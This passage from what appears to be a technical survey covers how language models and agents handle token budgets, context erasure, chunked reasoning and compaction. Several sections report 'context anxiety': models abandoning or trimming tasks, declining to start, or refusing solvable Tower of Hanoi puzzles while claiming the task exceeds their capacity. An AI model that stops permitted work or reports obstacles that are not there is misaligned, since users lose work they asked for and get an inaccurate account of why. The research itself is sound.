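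The larger model's result fits poorly with budget internalization, because the model trained with about 1,700 tokens per problem but wrote 17,498 on AIME. It trained on prompts with three problems and was tested on prompts with one, so it may have learned to be brief mainly when several problems share a token budget. Another possible reason is that the training objective includes an anchor to the original model, which preserved long reasoning in experiments by Zavidnyi and colleagues.

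The training helps when problems actually share a response. With five AMC problems in one prompt, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 22.5%, while the trained version's fell from 87.5% to 50.0% and it used only about 1,000 tokens per problem. On AIME with five problems, however, the ordinary model scored 26.7% and the trained version 16.7%.

The researchers conclude that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties, but they tested only one kind of penalty, which always rewards shorter text. A penalty for missing a target length doesn't have that flaw.

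### Training a model to meet a stated length

Models without special training follow stated token budgets poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens on grade-school maths when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told the original Qwen3.5-4B that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens, its average AIME response shrank only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400.

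Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow such instructions. They added "Think for $n$ tokens" to each maths problem, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

where $\ell$ is the actual length and $\alpha = 0.0003$. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens still earns 0.7, more than any wrong answer can. This version, L1-Exact, has to fill the budget even on easy problems, so they trained it further with a reward that treats $n$ as a maximum:

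$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - \ell) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With the same $\alpha$ and a maximum of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model can't gain reward by giving up.

L1's average length was within about 3% of the target on maths, but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Because these figures use average lengths, answers that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short, and single answers may miss by more. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the same starting model under budget forcing, which often interrupts the reasoning halfway.

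Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in L1's 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs. This is some of the better evidence that a model can adapt its reasoning to a limit it knows about. L1 seems to drop much of its checking when it has few tokens to use. Word counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it also picks a shorter method from the start.

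L1 was affected by its own training cap. The starting model had trained with up to 24,000 tokens, but L1 trained with up to 4,000, and the longest length requested in tests was 3,600. L1-Max matched a version of the starting model trained under the same cap without length control. It is unknown whether L1-Max could still make good use of 24,000 tokens.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) uses the same two rewards but extends the range of budgets, which run from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The model trains for about 300 steps on exact lengths, then about 100 on maximum lengths. *CtrlCoT* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning instead. It collects solutions of different lengths to the same problem and labels each with its token count, so the model learns what a solution of each length looks like.

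Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that stating the budget during training might prevent budget internalization, because the model could tie brevity to the instruction and still reason at length without it. In their own trial, however, a Qwen model trained with a stated budget of 4,000 tokens averaged only 5,600 tokens on AIME when the prompt mentioned no budget. But every training prompt stated the same number, so the model had little reason to learn what the number meant. Training with random targets, as in L1, provides that reason.

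### Erasing finished steps

The methods described so far limit how much a model writes. Other methods let the total length grow and limit only how much stays in the context window at once. By Li and Wang's theorem, the window only has to hold the memory the computation needs.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, give the model three extra tokens. One opens a piece of work, one separates the working from its result and one closes the piece. Writing these as $\langle$, $\mid$ and $\rangle$, the software applies a single rule whenever the model closes a piece:

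$$C\,\langle\, T \mid A\,\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; C\,A$$

The earlier context $C$ and the result $A$ stay, and the working $T$ disappears. To add $17 \times 6$ and $23 \times 4$, the model might open a piece, write $60 + 42 = 102$ as its working, give 102 as the result and close it. Only "102" remains from that piece when the model starts the second product. Pieces can contain other pieces, like function calls in a computer program.

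Erasing finished work suits searches that try one option after another. In 3-SAT, a puzzle about whether true and false values can be assigned to variables so that a logical formula holds, the model tries "true" for one variable, works through the consequences and keeps only the result before it tries "false". The context window then has to hold only one path through the tree of choices instead of the whole tree. On a harder version of this problem with ten variables, erasing cut the longest sequence from 151,661 tokens to 649.

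The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on step-by-step records of algorithms solving problems, and these records already included the markers. The main test was Einstein's puzzle, which describes five houses through clues such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one who keeps birds" and asks who owns the fish. A network with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens got 97% right with erasing and 25% without, where guessing would give 20%. Erasing reduced the longest sequence from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. The network did poorly with an ordinary chain of thought because most of it didn't fit in the window.

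Yang, Srebro and colleagues also prove that a transformer with this kind of erasing can use $O(T)$ tokens and a context window of $O(S)$ to simulate a Turing machine that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells of memory. Li and Wang's basic queue construction, which keeps copying the memory, can take $O(T \cdot S)$ tokens. In the PENCIL proof, the model copies its memory only when the text has grown to more than twice the length of that memory. Each copy of $S$ tokens follows roughly $S$ tokens of new work, so copying increases the total by only a constant factor.

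Erasing is permanent, so if a result is wrong or incomplete, the model can't go back to the working to check it. The model also has to be trained to recognize when a piece of work is finished. Here it learned this from records of algorithms that already solve the problem, but nobody has such records for most of the tasks people give language models. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the erasing rule with an external memory, where a model can store what it may need later.

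### Reasoning in fixed-size chunks

Aghajohari and colleagues use a cruder rule that needs no markers or worked examples. Their method, Delethink, goes as follows:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software clears the window and starts a new prompt with the problem, the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning and the most recent 4,000.
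3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software repeats the second step.
4. After at most five chunks, or 24,000 tokens in total, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces all the chunks of a successful attempt.

The researchers keep the first 100 tokens because these may contain the model's plan. Beyond those, the context holds only the most recent 4,000 tokens, so the model has to learn to restate whatever it still needs before it is dropped.

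A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink did at least as well on maths competitions as one trained on unbroken chains of 24,000 tokens. It also kept improving when the researchers let it reason for up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the ordinary model levelled off at its training cap. The Delethink model may have kept improving, even though it too got no reward for unfinished attempts, because it never has more than about 8,000 tokens in its window and can't tell whether it is in its second chunk or its fifth. It would then have no way of learning to stop as 24,000 tokens approach.

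Delethink saves more computation as the reasoning gets longer. An unbroken chain of 96,000 tokens requires about $96{,}000^2/2 \approx 4.6$ billion comparisons in each attention head. Split into chunks, the same reasoning takes 23 windows of 8,000 tokens, or about $23 \times 8{,}000^2/2 \approx 0.74$ billion comparisons, including those for rereading the carried-over text. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 94,000 tokens of reasoning would take 27 months on a single H100 chip with unbroken chains and 7 months with Delethink. Below about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can be slower because attention accounts for less of the total computation. After 150 more training steps with a 96,000-token limit, the model scored 49% on AIME 2024, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

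Chunk size limits how much the model can keep track of. In training, chunks of 4,000 tokens worked slightly worse than chunks of 8,000, and chunks of 2,000 worked clearly worse. To try to make the method fail, the researchers tested it on crosswords, where a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. They used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, without Delethink training. Reasoning in chunks worked about as well as reasoning in one long chain on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids, because words found early could drop out of the window.

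### Drafting and distilling

The most recent tokens may not be the most important ones to carry over. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) have the model choose what to keep. In each round, the model writes several independent solutions in parallel, then condenses them into a short workspace. The next round starts with only the problem and that workspace. One setup used sixteen solutions in the first round, eight in the second and four in the third, followed by a single final answer.

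The workspace can be a written summary of where the drafts agree and disagree, which intermediate results they reached and which questions remain open. It can also be a few complete solutions that the model rated highly. Either way, the reasoning behind each draft is lost, as is any draft that wasn't selected.

On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of thought, 81.5% when it repeatedly revised a single solution and 86.7% with parallel drafts. Madaan and colleagues compare the three methods at about 49,000 tokens, but they count only the tokens on the path to the final answer, not those in discarded drafts. A single response could be at most 26,624 tokens long, so the long chain probably couldn't use as many tokens as the other methods.

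Parallel drafts save time more than they save tokens. With parallel drafts, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.6% using 442,000 tokens in total, of which 172,000 had to be written one after another. Revising one solution 17 times gave 90.4% with the same total, but the model had to write all 442,000 tokens in sequence.

Accuracy depends heavily on what reaches the workspace. When the workspace held only wrong solutions, accuracy dropped sharply, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini, which seems better at spotting the errors. With a budget of 8,192 tokens per call, o3-mini scored 82.9% on AIME 2025 when it summarised all the drafts and 71.3% when it received two chosen at random, and a larger budget didn't close the gap.

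Training can adapt a model to drafting and distilling. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on AIME 2024 using one chain of reasoning and 75.8% using drafts and distilling. It scored 80.8% after further training in which half the problems used one round of four drafts, though part of that gain may come from the longer training. A model that practised drafting from the start of its reinforcement learning scored 79.2%.

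Reasoning Cache applies a similar idea to a single line of reasoning. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most about 2,000 tokens, discards the reasoning and continues from only the problem and the summary. In training, Wu, Qu and colleagues start the model from summaries of earlier rounds and reward it for reaching the right answer in the next round. The model may still learn to stop within 16,000 tokens, but this does little harm because the software can start another round.

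Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 39.8% on HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, when it reasoned in one chain of up to 16,000 tokens, and 56.7% with twelve rounds of reasoning and summarising. The problems dated from after the model's release. After training for the procedure, it scored 66.3%, and nearly 70% with half a million tokens. Of the problems that the original model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts, the trained model solved nearly 35% at least once in 16 tries of 256,000 tokens each, compared with 20% for the original model when it used the same procedure.

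The summary has to contain enough for the next round to build on. Before any special training, accuracy was lowest when the summary gave only the answer and highest when it ran to two paragraphs or more, but passing on the full reasoning was worse than a good summary. The rounds also have to be long enough. Cutting them from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000, nearly half ended before the model had an answer, the summaries recorded only shallow progress, and the model tended to start the problem over.

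## How agents behave when told what budget remains

In methods such as Reasoning Cache, software counts the tokens used from the overall budget and controls whether another round starts. A developer can instead tell the model how much of the budget remains and let it choose how to use it. Most of the evidence on this second approach comes from agents, because their tasks run over many responses.

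### One budget across many requests

An agent works in a loop. The model reasons about the task and writes a tool call, such as a command or a search. The software around the model, called a harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reasons about the result and either makes another call or writes its final answer.

Each round is usually a separate request. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the interface doesn't store anything between requests, so the harness has to resend the whole history with each one. An output cap applies to a single request, so it doesn't limit the number of rounds.

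Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token limit that the developer sets for everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. Anthropic's servers write a countdown into the model's context and update it as the model works. Only the model receives the countdown, so developers who want to track usage have to add up the tokens themselves.

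In Anthropic's example, an agent checks a code repository for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | New tokens | Budget remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results, 4,000 of reasoning and a second call | about 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results, 6,000 for the final report | about 81,000 |

The second request also resends the first 5,000 tokens, and the third resends 11,800. Counting those again would leave about 64,200 tokens after the same work, and the early steps would use more of the budget the longer the task ran. The countdown avoids this by counting each token once, when the model first generates or reads it.

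Changes to the conversation history complicate the countdown. If Anthropic's servers compact the history during a turn, the tokens already used still count. If the harness writes its own summary, it has to report how much budget remains, or the countdown restarts from the full amount. A harness that subtracts tokens and also resends them counts them twice, which makes the model finish too early. A new user message starts a fresh budget, but the countdown currently includes earlier turns that remain in the context, so a follow-up such as "Continue" may begin with part of its budget already used.

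Anthropic's task budget is advisory. The model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt, and only the output cap on each request is a hard limit. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, from the time of Claude Fable 5, warns that if the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes hours, the model may decline to start, narrow the task drastically or stop early with a partial result. The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is also 20,000 tokens.

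### Context anxiety

A model can also stop early when it has plenty of context left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls this "context anxiety". Devin is Cognition's coding agent, which works in sessions lasting several hours.

Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use the running count of its remaining context to keep working until the end of a task. Cognition, however, found that when the model seemed to estimate that its context window was almost full, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise figures. Cognition doesn't explain how its findings fit with the count that Anthropic provides.

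Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop the context anxiety, but repeating them at the end helped. Cognition also enabled the model's million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. This suggests that the model was responding to its estimate of the limit, since the amount of text in the window could be the same as before. The result also distinguishes context anxiety from context rot, the decline in accuracy as the window fills.

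Cognition's account shows that the behaviour occurred in real work, but it includes no rates or controlled comparison. Devin's own prompts and tools may have contributed. We also can't tell how many of the abandoned tasks the model would have completed if it had continued.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own agents. It reports that compaction wasn't enough to fix the problem in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Its engineers switched to context resets, which clear the window and start a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, so they dropped the resets.

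According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Claude Fable 5 can still occasionally suggest a new session or trim its own work in very long sessions, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where possible. Its recommended prompt in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still includes the instruction "Do not stop because the context or session is long."

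This advice is in tension with task budgets, which depend on a countdown. The model has to treat two similar numbers differently, because a task budget is meant to make it finish sooner, while a nearly full context window is no reason to stop if the harness can compact it.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured context anxiety more systematically. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, all solvable within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then checked the reasoning for claims that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. A failure counted as anxiety-driven if the tested model gave up while making such a claim.

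By this measure, anxiety caused 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both models refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. These results give some support to Lawsen's suggestion that models in the Apple study cut their answers short by choice. The share was only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5's low figure is consistent with Cognition's observations, which came from long sessions as the context window filled, not from answers to a single puzzle.

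The researchers attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of token use. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens its answer had taken. Models that had expressed anxiety overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But the anxiety could have caused the overestimates, because a model that has just written that a task is too long may then give a high estimate. A model may also write that the token limit is the problem when it actually can't solve the puzzle.

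Fine-tuning on correct solutions that showed no sign of anxiety reduced the behaviour by more than half. This suggests that training can change at least part of it without making the model larger.

### Estimating how much work is left

Stopping early is sensible if the rest of the task won't fit in the budget, so an agent needs some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models in four environments. The agents pushed boxes in Sokoban, answered questions by searching for documents (Search-R1), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench) and managed a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

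Each agent first attempted the task with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or label the task impossible. Asking during a replay kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

If the true remaining cost is $R$ and the model gives a range from $a$ to $b$, its score is

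$$\mathbb{1}[a \le R \le b] \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{b-a}{R}\right)$$

When 1,000 tokens remain, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful, and a range of 1,050 to 1,100 scores zero because it does not include 1,000.

The table compares task success on SWE-bench with how often the model's range contained the true cost. The last two columns cover all four environments and show the effect of stopping a run the first time the model calls it impossible. A false alarm is an "impossible" verdict in a run that later succeeded.

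| Model | SWE-bench success | Ranges containing the true cost | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 4.9% |

Agents that succeeded more often weren't reliably better at estimating. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but they apply this figure to the ranges in one place and to the feasibility verdicts in another. Because the warehouse task has no success rate, the correlation is based on only 15 combinations of model and environment, so its true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7.

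In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the change in these judgments came in the last fifth of the run.

This optimism is compatible with context anxiety because the two involve different estimates. The model Cognition observed misjudged how much context it had left, while the BAGEN agents, which worked without a limit, misjudged how much work was left. An agent could make both mistakes, starting a task that won't fit and then rushing the end of it.

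Even late warnings can save tokens. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" verdict saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens spent asking for an estimate at every step. They were close to zero on Search-R1, where runs are short.

Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate its budget in Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of its feasibility judgments from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges contained the budget actually needed 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further reinforcement learning. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different task. Models seem to learn how much budget one kind of task needs more easily than how to estimate budgets in general.

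### Showing search agents their remaining calls

BAGEN tests forecasting, but an agent that forecasts badly could still adjust its behaviour when it knows its budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Both tools had call limits. In one condition, a budget tracker added the number of calls used and remaining after every tool result. It also gave the agent brief advice at the start on how to behave at different budget levels.

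With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, though chance alone would be unlikely to make all nine positive. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
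|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

With a tenth of the allowance, the agent with the tracker matched the ordinary agent and cost 31% less. When both were limited to 10 calls, however, it cost about 31% more. The tracker therefore made the agent use more of a small allowance rather than making it more frugal. This apparently helped, since the agent opened nearly twice as many pages.

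Without a tracker, the agent used only about 14 of its 100 permitted searches, stopping because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Showing the remaining budget made this agent more likely to continue, but seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 stop. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the tracker also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources. Liu and colleagues don't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the budget figures.

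Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a system that uses the remaining budget to plan. The agent keeps a tree of steps, including failed ones so that it doesn't repeat them. Each time it proposes an answer, it checks the answer against every clue in the question. It then decides whether to accept the answer, continue in the same direction or try another, depending partly on how many calls remain. They report that BATS reached higher accuracy than competing methods with fewer tool calls and at lower cost.

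### Training agents on stated budgets

Small models gain less from just being told their budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code to operate simulated apps. The prompt stated the total and remaining budget every turn. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time.

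The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, choosing the budget at random from a fixed set for each task. They trained separate versions for budgets in steps, tokens and calls to the apps, and compared several rewards. Four of them work like this:

| Reward | Success within budget | Success over budget | Failure within budget | Failure over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
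| Trunc | 1 | Cut off at the limit | 0 | Cut off at the limit | 7.56 points |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 points |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Dual | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 points |

The last column shows how far, on average, each reward fell short of the best one at the same budget. It counts only tasks completed within the budget, across AppWorld and a simple grid world called BabyAI. Dual's penalty depends on how far the agent overspends and how often it has overspent at that budget.

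Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the budget, but Gate lets the agent continue past the limit during training. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this helps because training can then discourage the actions taken after the limit. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

The better rewards raised task success within the budget and the share of runs that stayed within it. Models trained only to complete tasks improved less, even though their prompts contained the same budget information. They used about the same number of steps and tokens whatever the budget, while the budget-trained models used more when the budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. App calls were an exception, since their number depended mainly on the difficulty of the task.

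Some of the trained agents changed their method to fit the budget. They made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Putting several calls into one program saves steps. These averages cover only runs that finished within the budget, and when the budget is small, runs with many calls per step are more likely to finish. But models trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget under the same selection, so selection can't explain the whole difference. The change in method is more direct evidence of planning for a limit than a higher score alone.

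The AppWorld improvements extended to step and call budgets not used in training, including some outside the training range. With step budgets, they also extended to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and, without further training, to ASTRA, a separate benchmark for personal assistants. The agents still wrote Python on ASTRA, so it isn't clear how well the skill would transfer to agents that work very differently. Training on many budgets probably matters, because the Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with one fixed budget stayed brief even when the prompt mentioned no budget.

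### Who decides when to compact

Even an agent with a large task budget has to fit its history into the context window. Most harnesses automatically compact the history into a summary when the window is nearly full. In *CompactionRL* (2026), changing only the model that wrote the summaries greatly changed how many tasks the agent completed, so the quality of the summaries matters as well as the model's skill at the task.

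Anthropic's results on BrowseComp also suggest that models differ in how well they use compaction. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of the size of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are also better at searching, so not all of the improvement comes from better summaries.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic compaction with letting the model decide when and what to compact. The automatic version summarised the history at 80% of the context budget and kept the instructions and the ten most recent events in full. In the other version, the model could replace any part of its history with a summary and retrieve the original later. The model received a live indicator of how full the context was, an instruction to consider compacting only once it was 85% full, and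 a warning near the limit.

The main test had 90 questions about US government finances, which the agents answered by reading long documents. With a context budget of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 scored 41% with automatic compaction and 43% when it managed its own context, but read 41% fewer tokens in total when managing its own. The advantage of self-managed context shrank as the budget grew, and was much smaller on a set of machine-learning competitions that needed less context.

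GPT's improvement can't all be attributed to better timing, because GPT could also choose what to summarise and recover the originals. It went back to archived material after 19% of its compactions. Small budgets may also have particularly disadvantaged the automatic version, since the ten events it always kept could include long documents.

Claude Opus 5.5 used the option to edit its context in only 4% of tasks, and did worse than with automatic compaction when budgets were small. At 64,000 tokens, it usually answered when it got the warning, while the other models mostly compacted and continued. This resembles Sonnet 4.5's early wrapping up, except that Opus's context really was almost full. Opus could still have made room, so answering immediately probably lowered its accuracy somewhat.

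Without the instruction to wait until 85%, several models compacted much earlier than they needed to. With a 128,000-token context budget, the median first compaction came at 29% for Kimi and 16% for Opus. Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, but GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. Kimi's developers penalised overly long attempts in training, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it had plenty.

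Training can also teach a model when to compact its context. The coding agent in *AutoCompact* (2026) learned to do so at natural breaks, such as between finding a bug's cause and fixing it. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, it solved fewer tasks. Compaction itself therefore contributed to its success, along with whatever else it had learned about coding.

### Notes and files outside the window

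How much an agent loses through compaction depends on where it keeps its progress. A coding agent can reread the files it has changed, but a search agent's findings may exist only in the conversation. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), performance fell over successive compactions on search tasks and rose on coding tasks. It fluctuated on office-style workspace tasks, even though these had by far the longest histories, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

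An agent can protect such findings by writing them to a file. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, another search benchmark, rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on an internal set of search tasks, automatically deleting old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding a notes tool brought the improvement to 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, deleting old results reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

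The notes have to contain what the agent will need later. Anthropic compared two models playing Pokémon for 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only the second town. Its notes mainly recorded what other characters said, and two of its 31 files held almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 won three gym badges and kept ten files, sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as which walls were solid. Opus is a stronger model in other ways, so its better notes may partly result from playing better.

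Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes without prompting, and wrote more of them near the end of its context window. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes in place of its own memory system, performance fell. The model had paraphrased the task and left out important details, and it couldn't predict which ones it would need later.

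To limit this kind of loss with Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends asking for summaries that keep the user's requirements exactly, along with names, numbers, and rejected approaches with the reasons for rejecting them. The model's own explanations can be much shorter. After compaction, the plan remains as a list of decisions and remaining steps, and the agent has to redo any reasoning it still needs.
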